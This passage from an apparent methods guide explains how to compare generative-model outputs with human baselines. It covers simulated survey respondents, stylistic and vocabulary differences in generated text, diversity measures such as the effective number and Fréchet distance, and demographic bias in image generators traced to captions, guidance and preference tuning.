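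The overall score can also overstate how closely the models match real people. When the researchers scored everything against the 100 profiled employees alone, eight models outscored the average second sample of 100 real employees. But on the part of the score that measures the distribution of answers, the second sample got 0.99 out of 1 and no model got more than 0.90. The models made up the difference on parts where even two groups of real people agree poorly.

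The same data help to explain why the language models make groups look too uniform. In effect, the models answer as if the profile determined the response. Among real employees, a statistical model that predicted each person's answers from the profile beat a forecast that ignored the profile by only 1.0%. Two people with the same age, education and position answer almost as differently as two strangers. But when 31 of the language models answered 20 times for the same profile, their answers varied about as much as an even choice between 1.4 options, compared with 3.9 for the real population.

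These results come from one online sample of employees in one country, who answered questions about work. The gap may be smaller for political questions, where a person's party predicts many of their answers.

### Asking for probabilities instead of answers

If a model gives nearly every simulated person the typical answer, a researcher can instead ask it for the distribution of the group's answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites work showing that models describe a group's distribution better than they simulate it.

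Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 *decision models*, a type that became widely available in September and October 2026. These models return a probability for every point on the scale instead of text. When they drew each answer at random from those probabilities, the score for the distribution of answers rose to between 0.83 and 0.96, compared with a median of 0.75 for the ordinary models.

However, the simulated respondents were inconsistent, because each answer was a separate draw. A simulated employee could be delighted with the job on one question and miserable on the next. The score for the pattern of correlations between questions was at most 0.46, compared with a median of 0.73 for the ordinary models. Probabilities can therefore be useful for estimating the split on a single question, but not for learning which attitudes go together.

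Some decision models also misread negative wording. The employees' average answer to the statement "I usually resist new ideas" was 1.86 out of 5, while Microsoft-Decision-1 gave 3.86. A tester can easily catch this by including a few reversed questions with predictable answers. Models' answers can also change with the order and labels of the options, so a tester should shuffle the options and check that the result holds.

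### The case for simulation

Simulating a survey is much faster and cheaper than running a real one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė paid $15.05 to run 11 new models on 100 profiles each, or about 1.4 cents per simulated employee. A researcher can try twenty wordings of a question in an afternoon and ask questions that would tire or upset real participants. Argyle and colleagues recommended using silicon samples to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for human participants, which is a more modest proposal than replacing them.

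Some simulations have predicted survey results well. In work that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė review, simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. These experiments compare the averages of two groups, so it matters less if simulated answers vary too little. Park and colleagues used interviews to build simulated versions of 1,052 Americans, which predicted a person's survey answers nearly as well as the person's own earlier answers did, and better than versions built from demographic facts alone. A model that Kim and Lee trained on past waves of a large American survey filled in missing answers well but was less accurate on questions that had never been in the survey.

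Sceptics reply that the methods with the best results use the most human data. Simulating 1,052 people still meant interviewing them first, though the simulated versions can then answer further questions at little cost. Simulations would be most valuable for new questions, but there are no human answers to check them against.

Simulating more respondents doesn't help either, because a larger sample only brings the result closer to what the model tends to produce, not closer to the truth as it would in a real survey. The usual margin of error doesn't measure this difference. Ten thousand respondents from model A would still give the wrong result, that nobody feels strongly about cars in the city centre, but with a very small margin of error.

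Researchers who already have answers from a similar population may not need a language model. A *Gaussian copula* is a standard statistical method that generates artificial respondents with roughly the same answer shares and correlations between questions as a real sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted one to the 163 employees who weren't among the 100 profiles. It scored 0.82 overall, level with the best of the 47 language models, and 0.98 on the distribution of answers. It had an advantage because those 163 people were also part of the group it was scored against, but it stayed well ahead on the distribution of answers when the researchers scored it against the other 100 alone.

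## Comparing the style and variety of outputs with human work

Generated work can differ from human work in its style and in its variety, and each needs its own test. The first is whether a typical output has the features of human work, such as the mix of nouns and verbs in a story. The second is whether a thousand outputs vary as much as the work of a thousand people. A generator that wrote one convincing story a thousand times would pass the first test and fail the second. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's simulated employees had a milder form of this problem, as their answers bunched together in the middle of the scale.

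### Matching texts and counting features

Style depends heavily on genre. Academic papers contain more long nouns than film scripts, whether a person or a model writes them, so the human and generated samples have to match in genre, and ideally in topic and length too.

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 English texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and television and film scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They then asked six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3) to continue the first passage for 500 words in the same style, and compared each continuation with the second human passage.

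They named this collection the Human-AI Parallel English corpus, or HAP-E. To check that the results carried over to other texts, they built a second corpus, CAP, from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. They kept only the texts that all six models had continued properly, which left 8,290 in HAP-E and 9,615 in CAP. Some texts were dropped because a model refused to continue them. If those were mostly violent or sexual, the remaining human texts are tamer than the original set.

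A program then counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe genres. These are some of the results for GPT-4o in HAP-E:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on the rail, she waved" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she waved surprised him" | 2.6 times |
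| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "the rail and the deck" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The gate was locked" | About half |

To measure how consistent a difference was, which a ratio doesn't show, Reinhart and colleagues divided the average difference between the paired passages by the standard deviation of those differences. The result for participial clauses was 1.38. If the differences followed a bell curve, GPT-4o would have used more of these clauses than the human author in about 92% of the pairs.

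Vocabulary differed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Reporting the share of texts that contain a word along with its rate helps, because a single text can inflate the rate. Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one passage repeated it 308 times.

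A classifier that used only the 66 features misclassified 4.2% of the generated passages as human and 9.8% of the human passages as generated. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. The Llama 3 models were much closer to human style before Meta trained them to follow instructions.

Human writers also vary in style from one passage to the next, and a tester needs to know by how much. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average gap between model and human by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive human passages. A gap of three pronouns per 1,000 words is then small if people's own passages often differ by ten, but large if they rarely differ by more than one.

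### Newer models

Features that gave GPT-4o away may not identify later models. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, along with five small open models. They looked for features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading:

- **Inanimate subjects with verbs for living things**, as in "this asymmetry bites".
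- **Rare word pairs**, meaning neighbouring words that never occur together in a large human reference collection.
- **Stacked nouns**, as in "reader-patience budget".
- **Relative clauses without "that" or "which"**, as in "the house the contractors built".

All nine newer models used more of the first two than people did. Most also stacked more nouns, dropped more relative words in conversation, and put grammatically linked words farther apart.

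Clark and colleagues compared the models' essays with 2,934 highly marked student essays on the same seven assignments. For chat, they used film and television subtitles, which are a rather poor match for a conversation with a chatbot. The findings on inanimate subjects and rare word pairs are the firmest because they held in the comparison with student essays, which was the closer match.

The researchers also had a program translate each generated sentence into Japanese and back. This changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model could have said much the same thing while using it less. Most features did become rarer. Translation pushes any text towards common phrasing, so some of the drop would occur with human text too. But the Llama texts changed much less than those of the newer models, which suggests translation isn't the whole explanation.

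Style can also move back towards the human range between releases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the margins of error didn't overlap.

### Dialects and other languages

These results are for English, mostly standard English. Testing a dialect requires a human sample from people who write in it. A tester who compared generated Nigerian English with American news would count ordinary Nigerian usage as a departure from human style.

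The list of features also has to change for dialect. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now. A model could use this "be" as often as human writers do and still use it wrongly, so the tester has to check its meaning as well as count it. Programs that label grammar often make more mistakes on dialect, because their developers trained them mainly on standard English. A generator may also use a dialect's few best-known features far more than human writers do, and the rest less.

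Other languages need their own baselines too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* repeated its comparison in Czech and found that the models matched human style much less closely than in English.

*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared texts expressing emotions, written by six models and by people, in English and Arabic. Human text averaged 9.8 on the Gunning Fog Index, a readability formula whose scores correspond roughly to American school grades, while DeepSeek's averaged 3.6. The models wrote more simply than people in this study, whereas Reinhart and colleagues found generated text denser and more formal than human text. The findings don't contradict each other because the studies used different genres and models, but neither study shows that generated text is generally more or less complex than human text. The index is based on English syllable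 counts and sentence lengths, so its grade levels don't apply to Arabic.

### Variety within one text and across many

Individual texts can use varied words even when the collection as a whole is repetitive. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* measured vocabulary with a score that rises the longer a text goes without repeating words. In one creative style, generated texts averaged 191 and human texts 97. But *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared whole collections and found that people used a larger vocabulary and a wider range of phrases than models did.

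Both results can be true if each generated story is rich in unusual words but the same ones recur from story to story. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models with five prompts. Words from a list of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The list included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, as well as lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. These words are uncommon in published literature, so the models weren't simply following human habits.

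Looking for repeated words is an easy first check, but it misses stories that tell the same plot in different words. Two other measures can detect these shared plots.

The first is *pairwise similarity*, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. It is calculated like within-group similarity between faces, but with text embeddings.

The second is the *effective number* of distinct outputs. The tester sorts the outputs by their main idea and calculates

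1 / Σ *p*²,

where *p* is the share of outputs with each idea. The sum is the chance that two outputs drawn at random have the same idea. If five ideas are equally common, that chance is one in five and the effective number is 5.

Suppose a tester collects 100 metaphors for time from a generator and 100 from people.

| Time is... | Generator | People |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 80 | 30 |
| a thief | 10 | 20 |
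| a weaver | 5 | 20 |
| a train | 5 | 10 |
| a fire | 0 | 10 |
| a tide | 0 | 10 |
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 6 |
| Effective number | 1.5 | 5.0 |

For the generator, the sum is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.655, so the effective number of ideas is 1/0.655, or about 1.5. The generator is two-thirds as varied as people by a plain count of ideas, but less than a third as varied by the effective number. The effective number is closer to what a user would notice, since four requests in five produce a river.

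Some researchers use the exponential of the entropy instead, which gives rare ideas more weight. Here it is 2.0 for the generator and 5.5 for people. A report should state which formula it uses, and the two samples should be the same size, because larger samples pick up more rare ideas. The numbers also depend on the labels, so a tester who counted "a slow river" and "a rushing river" separately would get higher numbers for both the generator and people.

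### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of variety in generated text. The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models, and their main results cover 25 of them, with 50 responses per request from each.

When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case, including "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto, though this is less surprising because the same company makes both.

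A similarity of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. *Artificial Hivemind* used randomly paired responses as a reference, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs answered different requests, and two answers about phone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen. The current version of the paper states that this reference isn't a matched baseline.

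*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked for a fairer baseline. Using responses from 43 of the original models, the researchers measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas. The lowest average similarities between different models are therefore about the same as the similarity between two answers that express different ideas.

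Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of the original study's response pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

The two teams also disagree about the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues plotted the responses to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original responses. They found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so there was one dominant idea and many rare ones. The responses were therefore more concentrated than two equal groups would be, which does little to weaken the case that models give repetitive answers.

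In their own sample of 750 responses from 15 newer models, the measured variety depended heavily on the counting rules. The effective number of comparisons, by the entropy formula, was 6.2, but most of that variety came from 132 responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, it was 1.9. The lower figure is the better guide for someone who asks for one metaphor and uses it, and the higher one for someone who likes to choose from a list. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

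Neither study shows whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might well favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that a language model had written most of them. Writing published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoids this problem, though current models may have seen it in training.

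Models can repeat the same ideas in different styles. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular people, yet each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a plot of all the texts.

### Stories with a human baseline

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) included a human baseline in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where users write stories from each other's prompts. They chose pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second author was less likely to have copied the first. Ten models wrote stories for the same prompts.

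The researchers compared three stories at a time and asked which of two had a plot closer to the third's. This avoids scoring each pair and having to decide what a similarity of 0.8 means. A program made most of the judgements by comparing each story's themes, events and outcome. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 86% of the time.

For nearly all the larger models, a candidate story from the same model as the reference story was the closer match 80% to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, the human-written candidate was the closer match only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

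This is what we would expect if the models write something like the average story. Suppose stories are points on a map, scattered around a centre with variance σ² (the average squared distance from it). The average squared distance between two random stories is 2σ², but from a story to the centre it is only σ². A generator that always wrote the central story would be closer to most human stories than they are to each other. It would have no variety, but a test that only measured closeness to human work would rank it above the humans.

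The human stories came from one forum, and each had at least 100 upvotes. Readers there may reward surprising plots, which would make the human sample more varied than ordinary amateur writing.

### Writers who use AI help

Many texts are now partly human and partly generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which essays that people wrote with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays that people wrote alone. The model-assisted essays also made fewer arguments from personal experience. When models were asked for minimal edits to existing drafts, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while people revising their own drafts typically changed the rate of any word class by less than 5%.

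AI help can shift writers' style without reducing the variety among them. If every writer used half as many pronouns as before, someone who had used three times as many as another writer would still use three times as many. To find a loss of variety, the tester has to compare how much writers differ from one another with and without AI help.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that variance in the complexity of people's writing on several online platforms dropped sharply around ChatGPT's launch and stayed lower where more people used such tools. Other changes, such as different people posting, could partly explain this. The paper also made a more direct comparison, between human texts and the same texts after language models had polished or rephrased them. The meaning stayed largely the same, but the styles became more alike.

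Ideas can become less varied in the same way. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that Jiang and colleagues cite, writers who could ask a model for ideas wrote short stories that readers judged more creative but that were more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety was visible only across the whole group.

### Fréchet distance, precision and recall

For images, researchers often combine both tests in one number, the *Fréchet distance*. The tester compares the average and the spread of two sets of embeddings, one from real images and one from generated images. If μ stands for the averages and Σ for the covariance matrices, which describe the spread, the squared distance between real images *r* and generated images *g* is

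|μ*ᵣ* − μ*₉*|² + Tr(Σ*ᵣ* + Σ*₉* − 2(Σ*ᵣ*Σ*₉*)^½),

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. (The subscript 9 stands in for *g*.) A lower score is better, and 0 means that the two sets have the same average and spread.

With only one number per image, the formula shrinks to

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Suppose the number measures how crowded a street scene is, and real photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Generator A also averages 5, but its standard deviation is only 1, so it rarely shows an empty street or a packed one. Generator B has the right standard deviation but averages 6, so its streets are a little too busy overall. A scores 0² + 1² and B scores 1² + 0². Both get 1, so the score doesn't reveal that only A lacks variety.

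*Precision* and *recall* measure these faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator's range covers. To calculate precision, the tester draws a circle around each real image's embedding, just large enough to reach, say, the third-nearest real one. A generated image counts as realistic if its embedding falls inside any circle. To calculate recall, the tester draws the circles around the generated images' embeddings instead and counts the real images that fall inside them.

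Suppose 60 of 100 photographs of doctors were taken in hospitals, 25 in village clinics and 15 on home visits.

| Generator's images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, but only hospitals | 100% | 60% |
| All three settings, but four in ten images are badly distorted | 60% | 100% |

Recall doesn't check proportions. A generator that showed 90 hospitals, five clinics and five home visits might cover nearly all the real photographs and get a recall close to 100%. Recall can show that a kind of image is missing, but to show that one is too rare, a tester needs to compare the shares of each kind in the generated and real images, using a measure such as total variation distance.

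All three measures depend on the real images and the network the tester chooses. The Fréchet distance also needs thousands of images, because small samples make the generator look worse than it is.

### Pictures of human values

Photographs are a poor reference for an abstract prompt such as "a successful person", because the photographer has already decided what success looks like. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used people's own descriptions as the reference instead. They wrote prompts for 70 values and their opposites, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Four generators, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and FLUX.2, made 50 images for each prompt, or 28,000 in all.

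A vision-language model described each image, and a clustering program grouped the descriptions into 121 recurring scenes, such as a man in a suit at an office desk. A language model then merged these into 56 broader situations, such as office work. The human descriptions came from an earlier survey in which 227 people in Britain and 214 in India listed typical situations where a value mattered to them. The table gives the effective number of situations in samples of 50, calculated as 1 / Σ *p*².

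| Value | People | Average generator | Generators' most common situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 16.3 | 2.4 | Office work (70%) |
| Daring | 17.1 | 3.0 | Mountain hiking (75%) |
| A varied life | 10.6 | 6.2 | Socialising outdoors (25%) |
| All 21 values in the survey | 15.2 | 3.5 | – |

People associated success with things such as athletic training, exams and promotions, none of which made up more than 12% of their answers. The average generator produced a narrower range than people did for all 21 values.

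The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Each person in the survey listed between two and seven situations per value, which encouraged them to think of different ones. One person who listed four different situations would score 4, more than the average generator. The survey also asked when a value is important, while the generators had to show a person who has it. Asking each person to describe one picture of "a successful person" would be a closer match. Still, the human figure would have to fall by more than three-quarters under a fairer question to close the gap.

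The study also shows that varying the people in an image doesn't necessarily vary much else. For influence, the effective number was 7.3 for detailed scenes but 3.1 for situations, because different people appeared in the same few professional settings.

The wording "a person" could account for a small part of the narrowness. With that wording, about 90% of the images for positive values showed someone alone. When De Rosa Palmini and colleagues instead used prompts such as "an image representing success", 78% still did.

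### Loops of images and captions

Outputs can become more repetitive when one model's output is used as another's input. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator SDXL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this 100 times. The researchers ran 100 very different starting prompts at each of seven randomness settings, for 700 runs in total.

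One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures turned into people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final images fell into about 12 motifs, including lighthouses in storms, gothic cathedrals, palace interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues called the result "visual elevator music". Adding randomness made the pictures change more from step to step but led to much the same motifs.

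The figure of 12 is approximate. The researchers chose the number of clusters by finding the point where adding more helped little. This gave roughly 15 to 20 clusters at each setting of randomness, but 12 when they pooled all the runs. The drop mostly shows how rough the method is, since pooling can't make distinct motifs disappear, although the researchers took it as a sign that the settings share motifs. The final pictures are better evidence, because the same few subjects recur from unrelated prompts.

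The loop also loses information at every step, because 50 words can't describe a whole picture. SDXL uses its defaults for whatever the description omits, and LLaVA then describes those defaults as if someone had asked for them. Repeating the experiment with four image generators and four describing models gave similar clusters. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%.

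When people pass stories or drawings along a chain from memory, details also drop out and the rest drifts towards what each person expects. Hintze and colleagues cite such experiments but didn't run a human chain, so they can't show that the models converge faster or on fewer subjects than people would. Few users run 100 rounds without stepping in. Most of the drift happened early, and the changes from one round to the next had settled down after about 20 rounds.

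## Finding the cause of a gap

After measuring a gap, a tester needs to find which stage of the system produces it. The basic method is to change one stage, hold everything else fixed and see whether the gap changes.

| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| Training images | Count the people in them, with the same labelling method as for the outputs |
| Captions | Compare images whose captions mention the trait with images whose captions don't |
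| Data filtering | Count the people before and after the filter |
| Guidance | Change this setting alone and keep the prompts and seeds |
| Preference tuning | Compare the model before tuning with the model after it |
| Prompt rewriting | Save the rewritten prompts and count the traits they name |
| Labelling | Have people relabel a sample of the outputs |

Labelling comes last in the table, but it makes sense to test it first. The test takes little work, and there is no point in searching the training data for the cause of a gap that comes from a classifier's mistake.

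### Training images and captions

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions from the web, so outsiders can count who is in it. (For the smaller LAION-400M, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) supplies ready-made labels.) Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used the collection to check whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skews in its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts and sampled 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

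|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones. Their share went from 25 to 40 points below an even split, so the amplification was 15 points. The average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

Most of that average came from comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. Caption writers tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had captions that stated the sex, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions that don't state a sex. Women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions stated a sex and 10% in the rest, and the model reproduced the lower share.

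Captions and prompts also differed in subject. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or a basketball team, but the model mostly drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt.

| Training images used for the comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
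| Captions that don't state a sex | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |
| All captions, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions stated a sex and the model followed it 98% of the time. With only the other captions as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small. The 4.35-point figure also combines prompts with very different results. Occupation prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" left 1.11 points unexplained, but those beginning "a portrait photo of" left 8.72, so something besides the captions contributed to the gap there.

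A generator can match its training data and still misrepresent the world. Suppose women are 30% of a profession but 15% of the people in a generator's training images of it, and the generator shows 15%. It doesn't amplify the imbalance in its data, but it falls 15 points short of the real workforce. A second generator, trained on images with 30% women, could also show 15%. Users would see the same gap, but the first developer needs different training images or captions, while the second should look at the later stages. Bianchi and colleagues' finding about flight attendants concerned the real world, so Seshadri and colleagues' result, which concerned training data, doesn't contradict it.

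### Filtering the data

Developers discard many images before training, often using a program that scores each image on its visual appeal or how well it matches its caption. Such a filter can change who is in the data even if it has no rule about people. If it keeps 30% of the pictures of men and 20% of the pictures of women, a collection that began with equal numbers of each becomes 60% pictures of men.

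A tester who can't see the data before filtering can still test the scoring program by giving it images that differ only in the person's race or sex. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for several *reward models*, programs that score an image for quality or for fit with its prompt. Developers use them to filter data and to tune generators. Two of them, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of white people highest. For occupation prompts, the scores also tracked women's share of each job in American labour statistics, so a filter built on them would tend to discard images of workers whose sex is less common in that job.

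It is harder to say how much this matters in a real training run. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained longer than version 1.4 on a subset of LAION chosen for image quality. Its average amplification by the simplest comparison was 12.07 points, slightly below version 1.4's 12.57. The extra training on filtered images evidently didn't worsen the skew in sex, though Seshadri and colleagues didn't measure race.

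### Guidance

At each step of removing noise, an image model with guidance makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. It then moves further in the direction in which the prompt changed the prediction:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

The number *w* is the guidance scale. When *w* is 1, the formula gives just the prediction made with the prompt. Higher values make the images fit the prompt more closely but vary less.

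If sex were the only thing that varied between images, the odds of getting a man would be

*O*₀ × (*O*₁/*O*₀)^*w*,

where *O*₀ is the odds without a prompt and *O*₁ the odds with the prompt at a scale of 1.

| Men without a prompt | Men at *w* = 1 | Men at *w* = 2 | Men at *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the second row, the prompt gives an even split, but guidance still pushes the images towards men. This happens because the model shows mostly women when it has no prompt, and guidance exaggerates the difference between the results with and without the prompt.

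*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the total gap into a part present at a reference guidance scale and a part that appears when only the scale changes. For FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales of 1 and 5 (the default is 4).

Kim and colleagues also compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, with four prompts each. In FLUX.2, higher guidance enlarged the majority in 96.2% of the cases where most American workers in the job are men, but in only 39.6% of those where most are women. For Stable Diffusion 3 the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain with about 50 cases in each group. Guidance left the gender balance unchanged only where women were about 63% of the people in FLUX.2's images,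 or 61% in Stable Diffusion 3's. Below that point, it raised the share of men. To test whether this happened because the models lean towards women when given an empty prompt, the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards "male" and changed nothing else. The balance point moved to 50% for FLUX.2 and 52% for Stable Diffusion 3, which is good evidence for their explanation.

Comparing two models at different guidance scales mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the setting. Testing several scales avoids this but multiplies the number of images needed. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to reduce this work by learning a simplified model of the generation process and estimating the shares from it.

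### How preference tuning narrows outputs

In preference tuning, human raters typically compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the generator to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed where this leads for text. The best result under the training objective is

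new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model can complete "time is" with "a river" or "a thief", and 60% of raters prefer "a river". Under the usual scoring rule, the reward for "a river" is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds that the model writes "a river" rather than "a thief" by 1.5^(1/β).

| Penalty strength β | River, from a 50/50 start | River, from an 80/20 start |
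|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

Four in ten raters preferred the thief, but with a weak penalty users would almost never get it. The narrowing happens even with an accurate reward model, because training maximizes the score instead of matching the raters' split. Without a penalty, even a 51/49 preference would cause this narrowing. The weak penalty is realistic, since Xiao and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in some of their experiments.

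Raters' preferences may be a second cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which they call *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and used two untuned models to measure how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answer was more likely to be rated more helpful. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was clearly more predictable than the other answer than when it was clearly less predictable.

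If raters find two answers equally good apart from this bias, tuning gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where α is the strength of the bias. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.1, γ is 5, and a model that started with 60% rivers and 40% thieves ends with 88% rivers.

The evidence supports the direction of this effect better than its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average predictability per word or word piece, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some raters may have chosen the more conventional one because it was clearer.

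### Models before and after tuning

Comparing a base model, the version before this later training, with the finished one shows how much variety the later training removes, but not which stage removes it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by testing the open Olmo 3 models, whose developer also releases the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

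| Model | Training on example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference tuning caused the smaller loss in both models. The Think model's example answers came from only two other models, while the Instruct model's came from more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains the difference in the first column. That is probably part of the reason, but the Instruct model also started from the Think model's first stage, so its training differed in more than the data.

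Some of the variety was lost because the tuned models made fewer errors. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. For stories, which have no correct answer, the effective number of different outputs fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

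For images, Abdel Magid and colleagues kept three generators fixed and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward model's score. The prompts didn't mention race or sex. With HPS or ImageReward as the reward model, a classifier labelled people as white in more than 80% of the images that had shown Black people before the adjustment. With ImageReward, it relabelled more than 39% of the women as men. This shows the direction in which these reward models shift images, but ordinary tuning changes the generator itself and may not shift them as far.

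Comparing a reward model with the model it was trained from can show whether the preference data caused the bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) made this comparison for three reward models trained from CLIP, using all four models to score images of people of different ethnicities and sexes.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also proposed *verbalized sampling*, a way to get around the narrowing without further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. A tuned model may give the same joke most of the time when asked for one, but even its most likely list of five has to contain different jokes.

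The first three rows below give a variety score from 0 to 100, based on how dissimilar the texts are. The last row gives the share of valid answers that appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state".

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
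| Valid answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% |

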